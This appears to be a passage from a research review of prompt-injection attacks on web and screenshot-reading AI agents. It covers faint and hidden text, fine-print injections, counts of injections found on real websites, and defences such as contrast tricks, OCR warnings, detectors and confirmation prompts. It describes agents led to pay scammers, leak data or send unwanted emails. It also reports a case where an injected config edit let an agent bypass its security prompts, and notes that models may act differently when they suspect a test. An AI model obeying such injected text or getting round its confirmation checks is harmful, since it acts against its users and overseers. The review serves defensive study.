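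When the attacker changed only the picture, the attack succeeded on 45% of tasks against GPT-4o, 44% against GPT-4V, 43% against GPT-4o mini, 37% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31% against Claude 3 Opus. When the attacker could also change the text the agent received with the screenshot, the rate for GPT-4o rose to 68%.

Even in the picture-only tests, the agents received both screenshots and a text description of the page, which included captions that the agent's own model had written for the pictures. If a caption repeated the injected words, the instruction reached the agent a second time as text. The search favours lettering that models repeat in their descriptions, so this probably happened often. A screenshot-based agent that doesn't write captions might be harder to attack.

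Readers also can't tell from the success rates how faint the text was, because the search could choose font sizes from 10 to 150 and any opacity from fully transparent to solid. Li and colleagues measure stealth with LPIPS. A low value means that the picture changed little overall, but it doesn't show that a shopper would miss the words.

### How noticeable the earlier attacks are

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on LPIPS, because it reports both LPIPS distance and people's judgements for several attacks. The paper's own attack, also called MIRAGE, replaces an area of about 300 × 300 pixels, such as an advertisement, with a specially generated picture that contains no written instruction. Thirty people each saw ten pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE and one with an older attack, and picked the one in each pair that looked malicious. Each older attack appeared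 in 60 comparisons.

| Older attack | Times people picked it over MIRAGE | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Injection Attack | 58 of 60 | 0.209 |
| WebInject (noise over the whole screenshot) | 55 of 60 | 0.275 |
| Pop-up attack | 52 of 60 | 0.093 |

MIRAGE had an LPIPS distance of 0.068 and the pop-up's was only slightly larger, yet people picked the pop-up as the malicious one 52 times out of 60. The pop-up's distance may be small because LPIPS averages differences over the whole image, so a small but glaring box changes the result very little. This gives reason to doubt that a low LPIPS distance means text is hard to notice, although Li and colleagues applied the measure to single product pictures, where lettering takes up more of the image.

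The test ranks attacks against MIRAGE, but it doesn't show how many people would notice any of them while shopping or reading the news. The participants knew they were looking for something malicious, and had to choose one of two screenshots even if neither looked suspicious. Dai and colleagues state that people picked MIRAGE only 8 times in total, but the votes in their results add up to 22.

The 58 votes also can't be applied to the 20% opacity that Liao and colleagues used, because Dai and colleagues don't state the opacity in their version of the Environmental Injection Attack. They ran the attack without its added form field and describe their version as text superimposed on the page and highly conspicuous.

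Neither older attack worked well on recent models. The Environmental Injection Attack succeeded in 3.0% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 1.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the pop-up attack in 3.1% and 2.5%. Removing the added field had probably weakened the Environmental Injection Attack, and Dai and colleagues had an interest in showing their own method was better. But a visible, plainly worded instruction in the advertisement area succeeded in 13.5% of tasks with GPT-5.4.

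MIRAGE succeeded in 70% to 97% of tasks when SeeAct ran on the open model that the researchers had used to generate the picture, and in 8% to 15% when it ran on other models. These tests used saved screenshots and scored only the agent's next action, so they didn't measure what happened after that action.

### Text that people skip because it is dull

People also overlook legible text. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put malicious instructions in privacy policies and compared how agents and people responded. *Repeat-After-Me* is by a different team, despite the shared surname.

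The researchers took 39 tasks on 19 real websites, such as booking a flight or renting a car, and made six versions of each, one per type of attack. In the fine-print version, a privacy policy pops up before the task is finished. It contains commands, along with wording that makes collecting irrelevant personal data seem legitimate. An attack counted as successful if the attacker obtained such data or the agent acted against the user's intent.

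The fine-print attack succeeded on 29 of the 39 tasks (74%) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26 (67%) with GPT-4o and 7 (18%) with OpenAI's Operator. The three-task difference between Claude and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. Operator's rate is clearly lower, but Operator also often failed to complete the user's task, and an agent that stops early has fewer opportunities to do harm.

Of the 39 people who did the same tasks, 38 accepted the malicious policy. Accepting a policy is different from carrying out a command inside it, so this doesn't show that people were easier to fool than the agents. Some may also have read the policy and accepted it anyway. The result does suggest that a user who sees such a policy is unlikely to object. However, the participants were doing the tasks themselves, and someone supervising an agent might pay more or less attention to the page.

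Fine print has an advantage over faint text for an attacker. The length of a privacy policy can deter people from reading it, but the model still receives the text at full contrast. In *Repeat-After-Me*, making the text paler caused two of the three models to stop following its instructions.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents process a page more uniformly than people do and give fine print the same weight as prominent text. Two of the six agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, which accept only text, so they must have received the policy as text, although the paper describes such agents as perceiving interfaces "often visually". Chen and colleagues report similar success rates for DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-4o, from 66% to 74%. The fine-print attack therefore doesn't depend on a screenshot, and the study can't isolate how much screenshots contribute.

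### Faint text, a complete agent and people who miss it

None of these studies appears to combine the three things needed to show that faint text threatens people who use web agents: text of known faintness, a complete agent that acts on it, and evidence that people miss the same text.

| Study | Text on the screen | How far the agent went | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 20% opacity | One step on a saved page | None reported |
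| Cao and colleagues | Plainly visible | Full task in a test environment | None, since they assume that nobody is watching |
| Li and colleagues | Tuned to change the picture little | Full task on test websites | A computed image distance |
| Dai and colleagues | Conspicuous text in the older attacks | Next action on a saved screenshot | 30 people chose between pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary fine print | Full task on altered websites | 39 people did the same tasks |

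The Android study did use faint text against a working agent, but it included no test with people.

The missing experiment wouldn't need new technology. Researchers could show people a page with the faint text while they shop or watch an agent shop, without warning them, and ask afterwards what they had noticed. They could then give an agent the same page and check whether the order or the user's data had changed. The group of people would have to be fairly large. Even if none of 60 people noticed the text, the true share who would notice it could still be about 5%, because at that rate there is about a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 60 would notice. On a busy shopping site, even 5% could mean many people who might report the attack.

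## Hidden instructions found on the open web

People have been putting instructions for AI systems on real web pages since at least 2024. In March and April 2026, several groups published the results of searches for these instructions, and one group counted more than 15,000. The searches mostly examined page code, so they are much better evidence about hidden text than about faint text.

### What each group searched

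Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection. The archive leaves out most social media.

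Google reports that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't give the count for either month. The rise is hard to interpret without those counts, because an increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, while one from 1,000 to 1,320 would be hard to explain that way. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

On 3 March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which is based on the company's telemetry. The paper describes 12 cases and gives percentages for the attackers' aims and hiding methods, but it doesn't give a sample size or explain how the team detected the injections.

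*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten websites that the security company Forcepoint found by searching live pages for four phrases, such as "If you are an LLM". It doesn't give the number of pages searched or matches rejected, so the ten sites are examples, and the proportions among them may not hold for the web as a whole.

The fullest counts come from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The true number must be higher, because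 a search for known English phrases misses other wordings and languages.

The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and one instruction to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. A single site owner can therefore change the totals considerably. This is another reason to be cautious about Google's 32%.

*Hidden prompts in HTML*, by the web-data company Dataprovider, reports a similar search that found "dozens" of active sites. The number grew from July 2024 onwards, but the company gives no exact figures.

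### Pranks, defences and theft

Google sorted its findings into six categories: pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents, data theft and destruction. It didn't report the share of each, but it found only a small number of attempts at data theft and few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers have published. One site tried to deter agents by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

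Khodayari and colleagues do give counts, although one injection can have several aims:

| Aim | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
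| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of the disruption is harmless nonsense, such as a request for random numbers. Only 157 injections, about 1%, tried to make the system run a command, such as deleting a database. Unit 42 reports a much higher share for data destruction, 14.2%, along with 28.6% for irrelevant output and 9.5% for getting past AI content moderation. A security company's telemetry probably contains more dangerous sites than a general web archive does.

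The instructions on Sewani's ten sites also vary. One set is meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and another is a request for a poem about corn. Sewani describes everyone behind the ten sites as an attacker, but some may be bloggers having fun or trying to keep AI systems away from their writing.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. Operators have little need for faint text because they control the page's code and can hide words completely. Faint words in a picture are more useful to someone like the seller with the warranty line, who may only be able to upload product photos.

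### How the text was hidden

The table groups the hiding methods by whether the text would appear in a screenshot. Khodayari and colleagues often found several methods in one injection, so their figures add up to more than the total.

| Hiding method | Unit 42 | Sewani | Khodayari and colleagues | In a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, comments, metadata and attributes | 19.8% (attributes) | 5 of 10 | 10,779 | No |
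| Elements switched off by the styling rules | 16.9% | 2 of 10 | 281 | No |
| Text or elements shrunk to one pixel or less | 6.5% (zero size) | 1 of 10 | 1,358 (text), 851 (elements) | At most a trace |
| Text similar in colour to its background | 4.9% | The same one-pixel site | 2,397 | Only if the colours differ |
| Text clipped or covered by another element | Not given | 1 of 10 | 108 clipped, 1,860 covered | No |
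| Text outside the visible area | 3.5% | None | 20 far off-screen, 1,802 outside the window | Only if scrolling reaches it |
| None: the text is visible | 37.8% | 1 of 10 | 236 | Yes |

Other methods make up the remaining 10.6% in Unit 42's figures. Unit 42's chart description gives 18.6% for attributes instead of 19.8%, but the shares add up to 100% only with 19.8%.

Unit 42's and Sewani's categories don't match exactly. Both describe the site that asks for $5,000, but Unit 42 says the site's styling rules suppress the text, and Sewani says the text is in a comment. The owner may have changed the page between reports, or Unit 42 may count comments as suppressed text.

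Just over half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. Headers aren't part of the HTML or the accessibility tree, so these instructions wouldn't normally reach an AI browser through page code either. They are more likely to affect software that collects pages in bulk.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, lists one-pixel text, nearly transparent text and elements marked as hidden as the most common tricks. But only one of Sewani's ten sites used one-pixel or nearly transparent text, while four used comments.

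None of the reports counts faint text separately. The closest category is the 2,397 injections with text similar in colour to the background, about 16% of the total. But Khodayari and colleagues put text in this category if its contrast ratio was below 4.5:1, the accessibility minimum. That includes grey text at 4:1, which most people would notice, as well as white text on white, which can't be read from the pixels. In many cases another element also covered the text. Their opacity category, with 20 injections, includes only fully transparent text, so it doesn't show how often people use the 2% to 5% opacities from the Android study.

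### One-pixel text

A browser draws one-pixel text, so it could in principle appear in a screenshot. But the letters are about half a pixel wide, so two share each pixel, and a line of 60 characters becomes a streak about 30 pixels long and one pixel high. If black letters cover a fifth of their space, the streak is light grey, around RGB 204, varying slightly from pixel to pixel.

Those variations carry very little information about the words. There are 676 possible pairs of lower-case letters but at most 256 shades of grey, and many pairs contain about the same amount of ink. A program that knew the exact font might narrow the possibilities, but there is no evidence that vision-language models can. Even GPT-6 Astra misread most of Tang and Shin's eye-chart letters when they were 4 pixels high. Capitals in a one-pixel font are about 0.7 pixels high, or 1.4 on a high-density display.

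Enlarging the screenshot wouldn't help, because it never captured the detail. The dense packing of the letters also makes them harder to read. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) cites research showing that how accurately models read rendered text depends on how characters are grouped into patches. A patch 28 pixels wide would contain about 56 of these characters, all in a single row of pixels.

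The text on the one-pixel site in Sewani's report is nearly transparent white on a white background. White on white stays white at any opacity, so the text leaves no trace in a screenshot, although the page code would contain all of it.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested the page-code route with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, one each in a comment, a switched-off element, white text on white, an image's alternative text, a one-pixel element and plain view. Text extraction software dropped the comment and the alternative text but passed on the other four, including the one-pixel text, as ordinary page text. In a screenshot of the page, only the instruction in plain view would have been readable. The accessibility tree would normally have left out the one-pixel element, because Saxton had marked it as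 hidden from screen readers.

*Hidden prompts in HTML* wrongly suggests that OCR can read white text on a white background, zero-size text and off-screen text.

### Words inside images

In Brave's screenshot attack on Comet, the instruction was in an image, so searching the page code for known phrases would not have found it. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their text-based method misses injections in images and may underestimate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. Google's search has the same limit because it used the archive's HTML and extracted text. Finding no attacks like Brave's with these methods would therefore not show that such attacks are rare.

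Unit 42 found one page with an instruction drawn on a canvas. The page advertised military glasses as part of a scam, and contained 24 injections meant to make AI advert checkers approve it. Unit 42 notes that some systems could extract the canvas text through OCR. This seems to be the closest example in any of the reports to an instruction that an agent reads from a screenshot, but Unit 42 doesn't say whether the canvas was visible on the page or how faint its text was.

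To look for faint words in images, researchers would have to render pages, enhance the contrast of the screenshots, run OCR on them and compare the results with the text in the code. That takes far more computing than a phrase search. If pages with faint words in images were a tenth as common as the pages Khodayari and colleagues found, or about 0.8 per million, and were spread independently across the web, researchers would need to render nearly 4 million random pages for a 95% chance of finding one. They might find one sooner on shopping sites and other places where strangers can upload pictures.

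### Whether any attack has worked on real users

None of these reports confirms a successful attack on a real user's agent, whether through faint text in a screenshot or through page code. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the ten descriptions cover only what the pages contain, not what any agent did. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed advert checker.

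In 2026, the security company Zscaler found a scam site with hidden instructions for AI agents. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the site posed as documentation for a Python software library, and text positioned off the screen instructed agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. The scammer's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested. Even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent was fooled, because the site also asked human visitors for money.

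Zscaler also ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four of them made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a second site, which impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged it legitimate, but no model did when it could compare the site with the real one. These tests show that instructions on live websites can work on current agents, but they aren't evidence about faint text, because the instructions on both sites were off the screen or in metadata.

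Khodayari and colleagues tested a wider range of real injections. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, giving them each page in four formats, none of which was an image. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and for a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% for the raw server response. The rates for HTML and raw responses were low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. The plain-text rate may also understate how often models followed the instructions that reached them, because text extraction would have removed any in headers or comments.

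The lack of a confirmed screenshot case is only weak evidence that none has happened. A victim might notice an odd payment or email without connecting it to a screenshot the agent had taken hours earlier, and the page could have changed by the time anyone checked. The companies that run the agents are best placed to find such a case, if they log both the screenshots and the actions that followed.

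## What defences do against faint text

A faint instruction passes through several stages before it can do harm, and developers can intervene at each one. Software prepares the screenshot, may check it for injections, and sends it to the model. The product then carries out the action the model outputs. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against injections that anyone could read, so the results are only indirect evidence about faint text.

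### Changing the image

In their Android study, Zhang and colleagues propose enhancing the contrast of a screenshot before the model receives it. They didn't test this, but they expect it to make faint text "either visible or washed out" and describe the protection as partial.

The settings determine which of those two outcomes occurs. The seller's line about the extended warranty, for example, is in RGB 247, 247, 247 on white. Software could stretch the brightness values from 240 to 255 to fill the full scale from 0 to 255. The letters would then have a value of 119 and a contrast ratio of about 4.5:1, which most people could read. That helps if a person or a detection program checks the enhanced image. If only the model receives it, the stretching only makes the instruction easier to read, and the large models in the Android study could already read text at 2% opacity.

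The software could instead turn every pixel with a grey value above 240 white. This would erase the seller's line, along with any pale borders and shading that mark the edges of buttons and text boxes. It only works on nearly white pages. As a rough guess, Brave's attack on Comet used light blue letters (RGB 173, 216, 230) on pure yellow. These colours have grey values of about 205 and 226, so the software would leave both unchanged.

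In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences, including lower resolution and compression, on the images that their search had produced against each unprotected model. Halving the resolution and scaling the image back up cut attack success from 47% to 4% for GPT-5.5, from 47% to 25% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 85% to 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Saving the image as a low-quality JPEG cut it to 21%, 24% and 65% respectively.

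This test used high-contrast text. With both methods, attacks still succeeded most often against Gemini, which was also the only one of the three models that kept following instructions in pale text.

Shrinking the image would probably damage small faint letters more than bold ones. If the software halves the resolution by averaging, it blends a one-pixel stroke in the seller's line with the white beside it, and the stroke's difference from the page falls from 8 levels to 4. The capitals shrink from just under 6 pixels to about 3, too small for even GPT-6 Astra to read reliably, and scaling the image back up doesn't restore the lost detail. Large faint letters could stay readable, but people would also be more likely to notice them.

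Degrading a screenshot to hide faint text also makes legitimate small print harder to read. Capitals in ordinary 12-pixel text are about 8 pixels high, and halving the resolution reduces them to about 4, so an agent could misread dates, prices and conditions. Chen and colleagues report attack success for these defences but not how well the models still answered the user's question. An agent that can zoom in at full resolution would recover the faint text unless the software degrades the zoomed image as well.

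### Detecting injections in screenshots

SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues presented in April 2026, checks each screenshot and blocks suspicious ones before the agent receives them. It doesn't need a vision-language model, and works in four steps:

1. It converts the screenshot to greyscale, measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and calculates the variance of those measurements. Du and colleagues found that injected pages tend to have less varied detail than ordinary ones, so a low variance counts as suspicious. They set the limit at 4,450, aiming for at most 5% of harmless images to fall below it.
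2. It makes a second copy of the screenshot and inverts the nearly white areas. Any pixel with a grey value above 240 has its colour values subtracted from 255.
3. It runs OCR on both copies and combines the text.
4. It searches the text for prompts to click, requests for passwords or other credentials, invitations to follow links, and attempts to override the user's instructions. It then combines the result with the variance check to decide whether to block the screenshot.

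Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images. It detected an average of 66% of the malicious images across eight kinds of attack, with rates ranging from 13% to 82%. Its false alarm rate averaged 9%, with 4% for harmless pictures containing text and 14% for harmless screenshots. Each check took 1.81 seconds. GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections, detected 55% and raised no false alarms, but took 14.5 seconds.

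The false alarms are a serious problem for an agent that takes many screenshots. If each harmless screenshot independently has a 14% chance of triggering one, a task with ten screenshots has a 78% chance of at least one interruption. The checks would also add about 18 seconds. If injections are as rare as the 8 pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found, checking a million pages would produce about 140,000 false alarms and 5 correct alarms.

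The inversion step is meant to help OCR with low-contrast text. Without it, average detection fell from 66% to 57%. But Du and colleagues don't report detection at different contrasts, and their formula doesn't help when the letters and the background are both above 240, because the software inverts both and the difference between them stays the same. The letters stand out only if they are at 240 or darker, because then only the background turns black. The table applies the formula to black text on white.

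| Opacity | Letters before | Letters after | Contrast ratio before | Contrast ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 5 | 1.04:1 | 1.03:1 |
| 3% | 247 | 8 | 1.07:1 | 1.05:1 |
| 5% | 242 | 13 | 1.12:1 | 1.08:1 |
| 6% | 240 | 240 | 1.14:1 | 18:1 |
| 20% | 204 | 204 | 1.6:1 | 13:1 |

The inversion therefore makes text at 6% opacity very clear, but doesn't help with the 2% to 5% range that Zhang and colleagues chose for their overlays. It would also leave light blue on yellow unchanged. OCR software can sometimes read such pale text, as Borkar and Chen found with Google's service, but Du and colleagues used a different program, Tesseract. The variance check is unlikely to catch text that OCR misses, because the seller's line changes the brightness by at most 8 levels and would hardly affect the variance of a whole page.

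Du and colleagues give one example of visually concealed text, on what looked like an ordinary government form. OCR found only the form's own text in the original screenshot, but it found fragments of an instruction to override the user's task in the inverted copy. The paper doesn't give the colours, so the example doesn't show how faint the text can be before SnapGuard misses it.

### Discarding text that a user couldn't read

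A legibility filter would remove text that is too pale or too small for a user to read, regardless of its content. An attacker would then have to use text that the user, the site's owner or a moderator could also see. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a filter against faint injections.

A filter that removes faint text is easier to build for page code than for screenshots, where the software has to find the pale letters before it can paint over them.

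The limit is hard to choose. A minimum contrast of 1.2:1 would remove black text on white at up to about 8% opacity, which covers the Android study's 2% to 5% range. But it would keep the 20% opacity text that Liao and colleagues used against SeeAct, which has a ratio of about 1.6:1, and probably the light blue text in Brave's attack on Comet.

A minimum of 2:1 would remove those too, along with more of the legitimate text. A designer might use solid grey (RGB 204, 204, 204) for the sample text in an empty form field. Black text at 20% opacity on a white background has exactly the same pixel values, so no contrast limit can remove one and keep the other.

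Losing legitimate pale text can make an agent less competent:

- Sample text, or a placeholder, often gives the format for a date or phone number.
- A greyed-out "Pay" button indicates that something on the form is still missing. An agent that can't see the button might look for another way to pay.
- A pale footnote may say that a ticket is non-refundable, which the user would want the agent to know.

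The W3C's guidelines don't set a minimum contrast for disabled controls, so even a site that follows them can have text that the filter would remove. A milder filter could leave the text in place and tell the model that it is faint. The agent could still use a date format shown in faint text, but would have a reason to distrust a money transfer request written the same way. Unlike deleting the text, this would again depend on the model's judgement.

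### Telling the model not to trust the text

The other five defences that Chen and colleagues tested rely on warnings, OCR or both. Two add a system prompt. One of these tells the model to treat text in images as data, and the other tells it to use a tool only if the user's current message explicitly asks for it. The remaining three have GPT-5-mini extract the text from the image and give it to the main model as well:

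- With filtered OCR, GPT-5-mini leaves out anything it recognises as an injection.
- A second version adds a warning not to follow instructions that appear only in the image.
- A third version supplies all the extracted text, with a notice before and after it saying that the text is untrusted.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Treat image text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
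| Use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Filtered OCR | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR and warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

System prompts helped Claude and Gemini a great deal but barely affected GPT-5.5. The prompt about tools included an example of the kind of wording this attack uses, yet GPT-5.5's rate fell by only one point. Marking the OCR text as untrusted worked best for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and for Claude it worked nearly as well as the best defence.

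Filtering the OCR text did less, probably because the main model still received the original image with the injection in it. The warning addresses that problem and should also help with faint text. If GPT-5-mini misses a faint line, the line appears only in the image, so the warning covers it. But if GPT-5-mini reads the line and doesn't recognise it as an injection, the line ends up in the text that the warning presents as legitimate. The untrusted notices don't cover a faint line that GPT-5-mini misses.

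OCR requires an extra model call for every screenshot. Strict warnings may also make an agent less useful, because it has to follow some of the instructions on a page. The test doesn't measure this loss, because none of the users' questions required a tool. A defence that made the model refuse every tool call would have scored a perfect 0%.

The table probably also overstates how well the defences would work in practice, because Chen and colleagues didn't adapt the injections to the defences. They did run an adapted attack on a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can connect to the chat service Discord. OpenClaw's system prompt forbids the model to follow instructions in outside content, and OpenClaw wraps strangers' messages in further warnings. The attacker was a stranger in the chat who tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files.

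When the search adapted to these warnings, text messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini. Combining a text message with an image succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini. An attacker with only a product photo couldn't send the accompanying message, and the text in the image wasn't faint. But the result is good evidence that a warning can fail once an attacker can test against it.

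### Training and developers' published results

Developers also train models to resist injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that uses reinforcement learning to look for attacks that work on Atlas. In an example from eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the agent later went through the inbox, it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks of this kind.

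OpenAI doesn't expect training to eliminate prompt injection. In the same post, which Fortune (2025) quotes, it compared the problem to scams and social engineering and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, OpenAI expects that responding quickly to new attacks can keep lowering the risk to users.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model resists prompt injection better than Claude Opus 5. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) says it performed similarly or better on every injection test in the card. Neither statement gives an attack success rate or distinguishes faint text from conspicuous text. The summary also says that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so the improvement doesn't extend to every kind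 of misuse. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, under 9 November 2026.

The effect of contrast differs so much from one model to another that a single success rate wouldn't show how a model handles faint text. Customers could compare models on this only if developers published results at several contrasts and sizes.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites on which engineers test auto browse, the agent in Chrome. The agent visits what appear to be real web addresses, while a proxy supplies the simulated pages. Google does this partly because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Engineers could use these pages to test faint text by changing only the contrast of an instruction and recording whether the agent completes the attacker's task, without putting anyone's account at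 risk.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Product safeguards can reduce the harm even when the model follows an injected instruction. Chaikin and Sahib advise browser makers to isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing. In a separate session without the user's logins, the assistant in Brave's attack on Comet could still have read the faint instruction and tried to open the Perplexity account page, but it wouldn't have found the user's email address there. This protection works the same way however faint the text is. However, the agent can't check the user's email or order from their usual shop unless the user logs in again, and each login brings back some of the risk.

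Some AI browsers lack even the separation between sites that browsers normally enforce. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers early that year and found that in four, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. The browsers may have changed since then.

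Chaikin and Sahib also recommend that an agent open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks. In the Comet demonstration, the user started the assistant by asking who wrote a page, so a rule that only required the user to start the assistant would have allowed the attack. Requiring a request for each kind of action would have blocked it, because answering the question did not require opening an account page. This stricter rule would also interrupt many legitimate tasks, since users rarely list every site an agent may need.

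Asking the user to confirm consequential actions is a compromise, and there is some evidence that it works. In *RedTeamCUA*, Operator's confirmation requests cut attack success by about three-quarters when the agent worked from screenshots alone.

However, Zhang and colleagues point out that confirmation is weaker if the misled model decides when to ask the user. If the agent mistakes the seller's line for part of the shop's normal ordering process, it has no reason to treat the warranty as an unusual purchase, so it adds the warranty without asking.

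Zhang and colleagues recommend that the action itself trigger a request for approval, however the model interprets the screen. Software outside the model could require approval for every payment, message or file deletion. This is easy when the model calls a function named for a bank transfer. A screenshot-based agent may only specify a click at certain coordinates, and the software has to work out what is there. In a browser it can look up the element in the page code, but a button on a canvas or a remote desktop may have no useful entry.

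Some harmful actions also look too ordinary to need approval. In Brave's attack, the assistant leaked the email address by visiting a URL that contained it. Asking for approval before every page visit would be tiresome, and users might start approving requests without reading them.

An attacker may also be able to switch off confirmation requests. After the simulation, Chen and colleagues used an injected image and a text message to make a real OpenClaw agent overwrite a configuration file that it loads as trusted instructions. When the attacker later asked the agent to download and run a script, the altered file let the request bypass OpenClaw's security prompts. Confirmation rules need to be stored where the agent can't edit them.
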